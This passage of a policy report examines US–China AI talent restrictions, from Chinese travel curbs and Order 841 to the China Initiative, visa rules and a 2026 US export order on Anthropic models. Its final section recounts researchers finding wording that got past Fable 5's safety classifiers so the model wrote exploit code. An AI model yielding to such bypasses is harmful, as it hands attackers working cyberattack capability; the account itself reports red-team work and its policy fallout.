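The Manus case affected MiroMind, although Beijing never formally acted against the company. Chen Tianqiao, who made his fortune in online games in China and lives in California, has invested $100 million in MiroMind. It employs more than 60 scientists in cities including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle.

In January 2026 MiroMind told its staff in China to leave the country, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Dai Jifeng, a Tsinghua professor and one of MiroMind's main scientists, said he left because the company had tried to force him to relocate. Chen denies this. In March officials warned Chen's team against moving technology out of China unilaterally.

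*Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up, which has scientists in Singapore*, a Bloomberg interview carried by The Straits Times, describes Chen's response. MiroMind now forbids its Chinese and overseas operations to share information or code, moves as few people, data and assets between them as possible, and handles each region's business locally. Chen said the separation could feel like "cutting off our own limbs" but had settled the matter with the regulators.

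It isn't clear how much of an operation he still had in China to separate from the rest of the company. The SBS report says that no MiroMind employees remained in China by late April, though most of the staff were Chinese citizens and worked in Chinese. If that is right, the rules mainly restrict what the company can build in China later.

A firewall like this has disadvantages for China as well. When an engineer in Seattle finds a better way to train a model, a colleague in Shanghai normally hears about it within days, which is one of the easiest ways for a country that is behind to learn from the leader. With the firewall in place, the colleague in Shanghai has to wait for a published paper. Founders who mainly want foreign customers may also decide against having a Chinese office.

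### Travel limits: press reports and published law

Almost everything known about limits on AI researchers' travel comes from journalists with unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned such trips. That March The Information, a technology news site, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek employees. State-owned companies in China commonly hold senior executives' passports, but the practice is unusual at a private firm, and the report doesn't establish that the government ordered it.

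Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval before they go abroad. The Straits Times carried the article as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, but they did not necessarily have to wait for permission. Officials select people by their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the requirement covers.

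In September, China extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). China's industry and technology ministry didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions on either occasion.

The published law is narrower, at least on its face. On July 22, 2026, China's cabinet issued Order 841, the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which took effect on September 15. Article 4 lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country on several grounds. One is breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The commerce ministry and other central departments can make this decision, and the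 article doesn't mention a court.

| Measure | First known | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to visit the US | early 2025 | leading AI founders and researchers | press report |
| Company holds passports | March 2025 | some DeepSeek staff | press report |
| Approval needed to go abroad | May 2026 | selected people at private AI companies | press report |
| Approval needed for relatives | September 2026 | families of some AI and chip executives | press report |
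| Exit ban after a breach of export controls | July 2026 | any Chinese citizen | published regulation |

China's internet regulator defended the new rules, saying they target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the rules similarly in *841 号令深度解读*, saying they add no general requirement for approval to leave the country.

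The regulator's defence describes Order 841 fairly. Most engineers never break an export-control rule, and the regulation also covers matters such as visa fraud and criminals luring tourists into scam compounds. But the defence doesn't account for the reported approval system, which applies to people who haven't broken any rule. If Order 841 doesn't create that system, it must rest on some other authority that nobody has published.

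The regulation also gives officials a lot of discretion. It sets bans of six months to three years for people who commit offences abroad that endanger national security. It sets no length for bans over export control breaches, and the government has issued no guidance on how to apply it, according to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. Article 6 requires officials to tell people in writing why they can't leave and how to appeal, but officials can withhold this information when sharing it might harm national security. Mark Jia, a Georgetown University law professor quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), points out how broadly China defines national security and doubts that even these basic protections would hold.

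Order 841 may change less in practice than the headlines implied. If the reports about Manus are correct, officials stopped its founders from leaving China six months before the regulation took effect. CISTEC reads Article 4 as giving bans of this kind a clear legal basis. The article also makes such bans known to every researcher in China, which may be part of the purpose.

### Do the limits help or hurt?

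The obvious aim is to stop knowledge and people from going to the United States. If only knowledge mattered, the limits would seem to hurt China more than they help it. A country that is behind has more to learn from abroad than to hide, and an engineer who can't visit San Francisco also can't hear what people there are saying. Chinese labs already publish many of their best ideas in detailed technical reports alongside their open-weight models, so an American lab can read how DeepSeek made attention use less computation.

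Retaining staff is a better reason to limit travel. Someone who leaves DeepSeek for Meta takes unpublished know-how and years of future work with them, and a travel limit makes such a move harder to arrange. Losing even a few people could do a lot of damage, because the most important work at these companies depends on fairly small teams.

But the limits may also discourage people from coming back. Until recently, a Chinese researcher in California could take a post in Beijing and return to America if it went badly. The approval system makes it harder to leave again. It is most likely to affect the people China most wants to attract, because officials pick names by importance. Researchers with families now also have to consider their spouses' and children's travel. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done a "very good job"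 of bringing talent home, but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". Bloomberg also reported that engineers with global ambitions may decide to leave China earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be listed.

No one has measured any of this yet. The counts of NeurIPS authors stop in 2025, before the approval system appeared, and most of the well-known returnees accepted their Chinese posts before May 2026. The effect is likely to be strongest among senior researchers who have already settled in America. The part of Article 4 on export controls covers only Chinese citizens, so it doesn't apply to people who have become American citizens, though Chinese law can still stop foreigners from leaving on other grounds, such as a criminal case. A rule for star researchers probably won't deter a new graduate who wants to live near family in Hangzhou.

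The warning about returnees seems more convincing than the official reassurance, because the reassurance concerns a different measure. Most returnees could reasonably ignore the warning if officials restrict only a few dozen people, but Bloomberg's sources say officials plan to keep adding names to the list. If they do, accepting an offer from a leading Chinese lab will increasingly mean losing the freedom to travel.

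### What is Beijing trying to achieve?

Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want AI to raise productivity in as many industries as possible, much as electricity did. He told the House committee that they aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. As evidence, he cites AI Plus and a national AI plan from 2017. The state's preference for robots and factories over ever larger models, which he doesn't cite, also supports his view. In his view, China is competing in several AI races at once, and building the most capable model isn't its government's top priority.

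China is competing well for users. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

Many people in Washington and at American labs instead see a race for the frontier. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that America and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead, and President Trump said that efforts to slow AI down could let China pull ahead. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports both statements, along with the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. Amodei's company competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from the chip restrictions he wants to keep. More importantly, his warning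 is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because a Chinese lead could be dangerous whether or not Beijing is aiming for one.

China's own conduct provides better evidence against Chan. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk openly of building AGI, as Chan acknowledges, and Xi has met the founders of both. Chan himself compares the push for domestic chips to the Manhattan Project. The government also decides whether a DeepSeek researcher may take a holiday in Japan, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted more AI in hospitals.

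Most of this conduct also fits Chan's view. Factories and hospitals need chips too, so a country that has lost access to foreign ones has good reason to make its own, whatever it thinks of AGI. Beijing has restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives at state companies for years, so the new limits may show only that it now considers AI researchers valuable too. Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. A government with that fear would want capable models controlled by people loyal to it, even if it had no plan to overtake anyone.

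The published documents support Chan's view better than the opposing one, but his own explanation makes it less reassuring for Americans. He attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to official priorities and partly to its shortage of chips and capital. The shortage could ease within a few years if chip production grows as planned, and the priorities might then change. The clearest sign would be a decision to give one or two labs a large share of the country's best chips for training, leaving fewer for the companies that put AI to use. So far, Chinese policy has mostly spread its support widely.

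## The China Initiative and visa limits: what restrictions on researchers did

The Chinese government has made it harder for AI researchers to leave China. The US government has also made it harder for them to come to the United States, and riskier for US-based scientists to work with colleagues in China. The US restrictions began early enough for economists to measure some of their effects, at least in universities.

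### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a programme to stop Chinese economic espionage. A Justice Department fact sheet lists trade-secret theft and "non-traditional collectors" among the programme's targets. The second was the department's term for people, such as university researchers, whom China had co-opted into transferring technology.

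There was no official definition of a China Initiative case, so counts differ. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, summarizes a count by MIT Technology Review, which found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, 88% of them of Chinese ancestry. Only 19 of the cases included charges related to economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. Many of the others concerned "research integrity", which usually meant a scientist had failed to disclose a Chinese post or income while receiving federal funding.

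By 2021 about a third of the China Initiative cases had led to convictions or guilty pleas. Of the cases against academics, only two involved theft of trade secrets and none alleged espionage, according to ASEE Prism (2022). In one of the best-known prosecutions, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and his research group broke up. A year later the government dropped the charges, admitting that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

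The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, after losing several prominent cases and spending three months reviewing complaints of bias, Roll Call (2022) reported. Matthew Olsen, head of its National Security Division, said that grouping cases under the China label had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to those cases, according to WorldECR (2022). Prosecutors dropped the label and some of the weaker cases, but Olsen promised to keep pursuing threats from the Chinese government.

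Supporters of the Initiative could point to figures on investigations and prosecutions. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case nearly every 10 hours, or almost 900 a year, in a statement quoted by the USC US-China Institute. About 80% of economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, according to the Justice Department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021).

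These figures are good evidence that China is the main suspect when someone steals American technology, but they are of very little help in estimating how likely a given Chinese researcher is to steal it. Simon counts more than 750,000 college-educated workers of Chinese origin in the United States. If all of the roughly 130 defendants of Chinese ancestry were guilty and belonged to this group, they would be about one in 5,700 of its members. Even if prosecutors caught only one offender in a hundred, fewer than 2% of the group would be offenders.

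### Fear and departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022 preprint; published in PNAS in 2023) reports the best-known survey of the effect on scientists. The survey covered 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them.

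The true percentages are probably lower. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and frightened scientists had more reason to respond. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both likely biases in their sample exaggerate the harm. The fear also had causes other than the Initiative. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence.

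Xie and colleagues also used 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China. By 2018, the yearly number of returnees was three to five times the 2005–2010 level. It grew faster after that, reaching five to six times by 2021 in every field except the life sciences. Much of the increase therefore came before the Initiative, and some of it occurred because more people had come to America. Wagner, Cai and Baas (2024) found in *State-Level Representation of Chinese Scholars Mobility to and within the United States* that the number of researchers moving in each direction roughly doubled between 2009 and 2018, and that the two flows were almost equal.

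Simon cites a Stanford finding that departures of China-born scientists rose by about 75% after 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. This was a large increase, but from a small base. Xie and colleagues say that the vast majority of these scientists prefer to stay, and almost nine in ten leading AI researchers did stay between 2019 and 2025.

### Effects on research

Two studies use a method called difference-in-differences to estimate what happened to scientists' work. Each compares the change in an exposed group's output after 2018 with the change in a similar but less exposed group's output. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between those changes is the effect of the policy.

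Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied American life scientists. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the government's medical research, began asking universities about hundreds of grant holders with undisclosed foreign support, mainly from China. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, studied researchers in China across the natural sciences and engineering, and counted the NIH investigations as part of the same shock.

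| | Jia and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 35,140 scientists in the US with past co-authors in China | 23,662 researchers in China with close ties to US co-authors |
| Comparison group | 78,086 scientists in the US with co-authors in other foreign countries | 17,858 researchers in China with close ties to European co-authors |
| Number of papers | down 2% | down 1% |
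| Citations | down 10% | down 6% |
| Papers in top journals | – | down 9% |

Scientists in both countries wrote nearly as many papers as before, but their papers received fewer citations. The American decline may be partly due to people becoming reluctant to cite scientists with Chinese connections, and Jia and colleagues can't separate this from a fall in quality. The pandemic may also have contributed, though the decline had begun by 2019.

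The effect in the US also spread well beyond the people under investigation. The number of known NIH cases had reached 214 by July 2021, equal to 0.6% of the exposed group. Scientists at universities with publicized cases did no worse than those elsewhere. In interviews, scientists said that any mistake on a form now seemed dangerous, so they no longer started projects with Chinese colleagues.

The average loss among Chinese researchers in the other study was modest, at roughly one top-journal paper a year for every 60 people. But the most-cited third lost about 13% of their citations, compared with 6% for the middle third. Most researchers replaced their American co-authors with people from elsewhere, but the replacements were less accomplished.

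Aghion and colleagues estimate that China would have published 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the collaborations had not been lost. This estimate is much less reliable than the others, because they attribute the whole decline in joint papers since 2018 to American policy, including any part caused by the pandemic. Chinese output in these journals kept growing despite the lost collaborations.

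A third study, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the result for China. It found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive, while researchers in China who had relied on American science lost little or nothing. The results probably differ because Flynn and colleagues measured reliance by whose papers a researcher cited, while Aghion and colleagues measured it by whom the researcher wrote papers with. After relations worsen, researchers in China can still read American papers but can't easily replace American co-authors.

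So restrictions on contact slowed some Chinese research, but they hurt the American scientists involved about as much or more. None of the three studies shows that the restrictions widened America's lead.

### From universities to AI companies

The estimates for the life sciences probably overstate the direct effect on companies like OpenAI. The scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed described lost NIH money, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to begin joint projects. An AI company doesn't depend on federal research grants and is unlikely to write papers with a Chinese competitor. Its staff don't fill in the disclosure forms that led to many of the prosecutions.

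One study of private American companies found almost the opposite of the university results. According to Flynn and colleagues, Sim and Hong (2025) found that skilled Chinese immigrants at these companies worked harder as tensions rose. They may have been worried about their jobs, in which case the extra effort isn't a sign that they were content to stay.

AI companies are more exposed to the second problem, because they hire from the same universities. Flynn and colleagues examined online CVs and found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes in science and engineering after 2016, and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Together these would leave about 18% fewer of these students working in America (0.85 × 0.96 ≈ 0.82), and most of the loss comes from people who never arrived. Many of those people went to other English-speaking countries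 instead of staying in China.

The decline began about two years before the Initiative, so the Initiative can't have caused all of it. The effects also extended to ethnically Chinese people from third countries, and enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility mattered more than any particular rule. If they are right, repealing a rule wouldn't immediately bring students back.

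Computer science is the closest field to AI that anyone has examined. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counts 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom started after 2018, and treats the shortage of older ones as a sign of damage. But a fast-growing field would have many new professors even if nobody had left. The count includes only current professors, so it can't show how many left. It does show that universities kept hiring computer scientists of Chinese descent throughout the Initiative.

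Some of the damage to universities may have benefited the labs. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, engineering and computer science faculty were especially likely to want to avoid federal grants. Computer scientists who give up on grants can move to a company such as Google, though nobody has measured how many did.

### Who can get a visa

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from entering the United States on a student or exchange visa for graduate study or research. It applies to those who have studied at, worked at, or received funding from an organization that supports China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. President Biden left the proclamation in force, and it has no end date.

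The government has never published a full list of the organizations. Applicants from seven universities with close military ties, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are the most obvious targets. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. The rule is based on applicants' past affiliations, regardless of what they plan to study, so it can exclude a Beihang graduate who wants to make language models more reliable while admitting someone from another university who wants to work on drones.

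In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". Within three months Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice the number then in the country. The reversal made Rubio's announcement much less important as policy, but a student choosing between Stanford and Tsinghua still had reason to wonder whether the policy would change again.

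Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon, whose figures by field imply that it had fallen 29%, to about 266,000, by 2024–25. The whole decline came before the measures of 2025, and the pandemic and better Chinese universities surely account for some of it. Mathematics and computer science had become the largest field, with about 63,000 students. About 87,000 students arrived from China in August 2025, when the first academic year after Rubio's announcement began. Total student arrivals were down 19% from a year earlier, and arrivals from China fell less than those from India.

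In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B work visas. His proclamation set the fee for 12 months and allowed the president to extend it. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued, but a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, and both groups appealed. Simon reports that people born in China accounted for 12% of approved H-1B workers in the 2023 fiscal year, and that two-thirds of them worked in computing.

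The fee affects the leading AI labs less than it affects start-ups and universities. Government guidance exempts people who change to an H-1B from another visa while in the country, so a lab that hires a Chinese student from Berkeley normally doesn't pay it. A lab that recruits someone from Beijing does, but $100,000 is small compared with what the largest companies offer top researchers. For a start-up or a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher, the fee could easily exceed a year's salary. If the fee has any effect on AI, it probably widens the gap between the richest American labs and smaller ones more than it changes the gap between America and China.

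### Qian Xuesen

People who warn against driving out Chinese scientists often mention Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance because it believed he had been a Communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then restricted his movements for five years, expecting his knowledge to become outdated. The United States expelled him in 1955, and he later led the development of China's missiles.

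Qian's case shows that a government can lose an exceptional scientist to a rival through its own suspicion. But the Soviet Union also supplied China with missiles, designs and engineers in the late 1950s, and the first missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. So China would probably have developed missiles without Qian, though nobody can say how many years later.

We also can't infer from one famous case how often such losses happen. Qian is famous because he succeeded, while scientists who went back and achieved little are mostly forgotten. He also isn't typical of today's AI researchers, since the government forced him out and most of those now in America can stay if they want to. China had very few rocket scientists when he arrived, but it already has thousands of capable AI researchers spread over many competing companies, so one more would usually matter less.

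Supporters of restrictions can use the same story to argue that America shouldn't have trained him. But he spent much of his 20 years in America strengthening its rocket research, and a ban on Chinese students in 1935 would also have deprived the United States of that work.

### Would narrower screening cost less?

The best argument for restrictions is that some Chinese institutions have helped obtain American technology. In 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. His operation had brought a GE engineer to China with an invitation to speak at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, another of the seven universities with close military ties. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Bill Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, testified in 2023 that China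 uses non-traditional collectors, people who are not professional intelligence officers, for the largest share of its efforts in the United States.

Joint research is a separate concern. The House select committee on China identified about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that researchers with American defence funding wrote with Chinese partners. More than half involved organizations connected to China's defence research. The papers are public, so the worry is mostly about what the Chinese partners learned while writing them. Deseret News (2025) reported that the University of Michigan had recently cut ties with a Chinese partner and that Republican lawmakers wanted Duke to end its partnership with Wuhan University.

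Simon accepts that these risks exist but wants the government to screen projects for them. Most university research would stay open, and officials would apply strict controls to a defined list of sensitive subjects, such as advanced chip manufacturing and military AI. They could consider nationality but couldn't exclude anyone because of it alone. He also wants federal money for university security offices, because universities that can't afford to check each collaboration tend to ban harmless ones to be safe.

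This approach would probably do less harm than a broad ban, which would also turn away the many Chinese graduates who stay to work in America. But nobody has tested whether project screening catches as many thieves, and Simon's evidence is mostly about the benefits of openness. A narrower rule could also still frighten researchers it doesn't target. When the NIH questioned a few hundred people, thousands of others changed their behaviour.

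It is also hard to decide which AI research belongs on a list of sensitive topics. A method for training a model to plan over many steps could help a hospital or an army, and a university would struggle to predict which. The most valuable secrets, such as how a lab trained its latest model, are mostly held by companies, so neither a ban on students from Beihang nor a better-funded university security office would protect them.

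## The US order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. This makes them useful to attackers, and also to defenders who want to repair the flaws before they are exploited. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in early April 2026, it said the model was too dangerous to release publicly (Albergotti, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic let selected organisations use it for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme.

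Even with this limited release, officials in Washington worried that some partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 2 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the order declared that the US wasn't creating a licensing regime for AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

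### Eighteen days in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like attempts to attack software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

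Researchers at Amazon found wording that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The requirement had no end date, and breaking it could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

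Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the episode a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its technical staff then spent two weeks talking with the Commerce Department, and access returned in stages.

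| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | open to the public | selected partners | no licence needed |
| June 12 | off for all users | off for all users | licence needed for both models |
| June 26 | still off | more than 100 US institutions | no licence needed for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 to July 1 | open to the public again | approved US institutions | no licence needed for either model |

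Lutnick's letter of June 26 let a list of approved institutions use Mythos 5 and exempted both their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The wording quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) does not distinguish Chinese nationals from other foreigners. Lutnick kept the right to change the list or the licence requirements at any time. On June 30 he lifted the licence requirement for both models, explicitly including releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

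Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more ordinary programming requests by mistake. At the same time, Anthropic promised the government early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious ways around the safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these promises partly as its own proposals, but Lutnick had already cited its commitment to work with the government on releases, so they were probably among the conditions for Fable 5's return.

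Access to Mythos 5 remained limited after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic restored the model only to American organisations the government had approved, and continued to consult officials about expanding access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### How serious was the danger?

The government said it feared that China, Russia or another country of concern would benefit from the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, published by Dawn. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He also said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

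*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, argues that suspending access before the facts were settled was the cautious choice if officials believed that rewording a request could unlock dangerous abilities. The argument has some force, because nobody can recall attack code once a hostile intelligence service has it, while the government can reverse a mistaken shutdown in two weeks.

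Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed very little. When it repeated the tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order withheld from Chinese users a capability that a Chinese model already had. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, not what someone might have obtained by taking the same method further.

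The way the dispute ended makes Anthropic's account more convincing. The government let Fable 5 return worldwide after the company blocked one technique for jailbreaking it (getting around its safeguards). Albergotti points out that every AI model has been jailbroken, so officials must have expected people to find other techniques. If they had still believed that such a bypass would give a stranger a cyber weapon, blocking one technique would have been a poor reason to let the model return. They may have decided that earlier access to future models was worth the remaining risk.

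More than 150 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to NDTV's *US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out that officials hadn't explained why they singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and that this led some people to suspect retaliation. That suspicion looks somewhat weaker given that OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a short list of approved partners.

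Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. The letter offered little such protection, because it was confidential and at first backed only by verbal evidence.

### How access to a model became an export

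The Export Administration Regulations cover physical goods and also technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an engineer in California shows the design of a controlled chipmaking machine to a Chinese colleague in the same building, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Under the order of June 12, a Chinese citizen with a green card could use Fable 5 without a licence, while a British engineer on a work visa couldn't. The order applied regardless of whether a person was under suspicion or came from a country that was a rival of the United States.

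The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national in the world, although one of the two provisions it relied on deals with military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but doesn't settle what counts as exporting one.

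Under the regulations, a deemed export happens only when someone releases technology or source code. There are at least three things Anthropic might be releasing.

The clearest is the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it without Anthropic. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observes that a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users.

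A second possibility is that some of the model's answers might themselves count as technology, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. That could justify requiring a licence for such answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole, so someone in Canada would have needed a licence even to get a recipe from Fable 5.

The department's own advisory opinions weigh against the third possibility, that using the model is itself an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, although a determined engineer can work backwards from it to recover the source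 code. Competitors can likewise learn about a model by collecting its answers, but on this reasoning that doesn't make each answer a release of the model.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote use of controlled technology. The bill is some evidence that lawmakers thought the department lacked this authority, though Congress sometimes passes laws only to remove doubt.

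The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest for customers sending requests from abroad. Yet the government was more concerned about customers, because they might carry out the bypass. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, leaving unresolved whether access to a model counts as an export.

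### Why Anthropic couldn't just block foreigners

Opening an account with an AI service usually requires an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. The service can see roughly where a user is connecting from, but a commercial virtual private network hides this, and location doesn't establish nationality. A block based on location would admit an Indian student in Boston and shut out an American tourist in Paris. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that an American user could also pass the answers to anyone.

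Business customers are even harder to sort. A bank may connect Fable 5 to an internal tool that hundreds of employees use under one account, and some tools send requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee's indirect use through such a tool could count as a deemed export. Each customer would therefore have had to check its own staff, which no company could have arranged on a Friday evening.

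R Street goes too far, however, in arguing that the part of the order on foreigners inside the United States made compliance "completely impossible". Its example is a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office, whom no location filter would catch. But an American employer has to verify that its staff may work in the country, so Anthropic would have known which of its engineers were on visas. It could have separated its own employees by immigration status within days. Compliance was difficult mainly because Anthropic did not know the millions of people using its service.

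The government exempted foreign employees of the institutions it approved on June 26, although it knew who those institutions were and could have required them to keep Mythos 5 from foreign staff. This suggests that officials had never seen foreign staff as the main danger. Export law can restrict only what goes abroad or to foreigners, so officials worried about a model's safeguards had to write a rule about nationality.

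### Foreign researchers at the other labs

People at other labs had reason to fear a ban aimed specifically at foreign staff. According to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as relayed in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but industry resistance kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order.

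OpenAI was one of the companies that resisted. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that weekend that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). This is OpenAI's own account of its lobbying, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show how close the government came to a ban.

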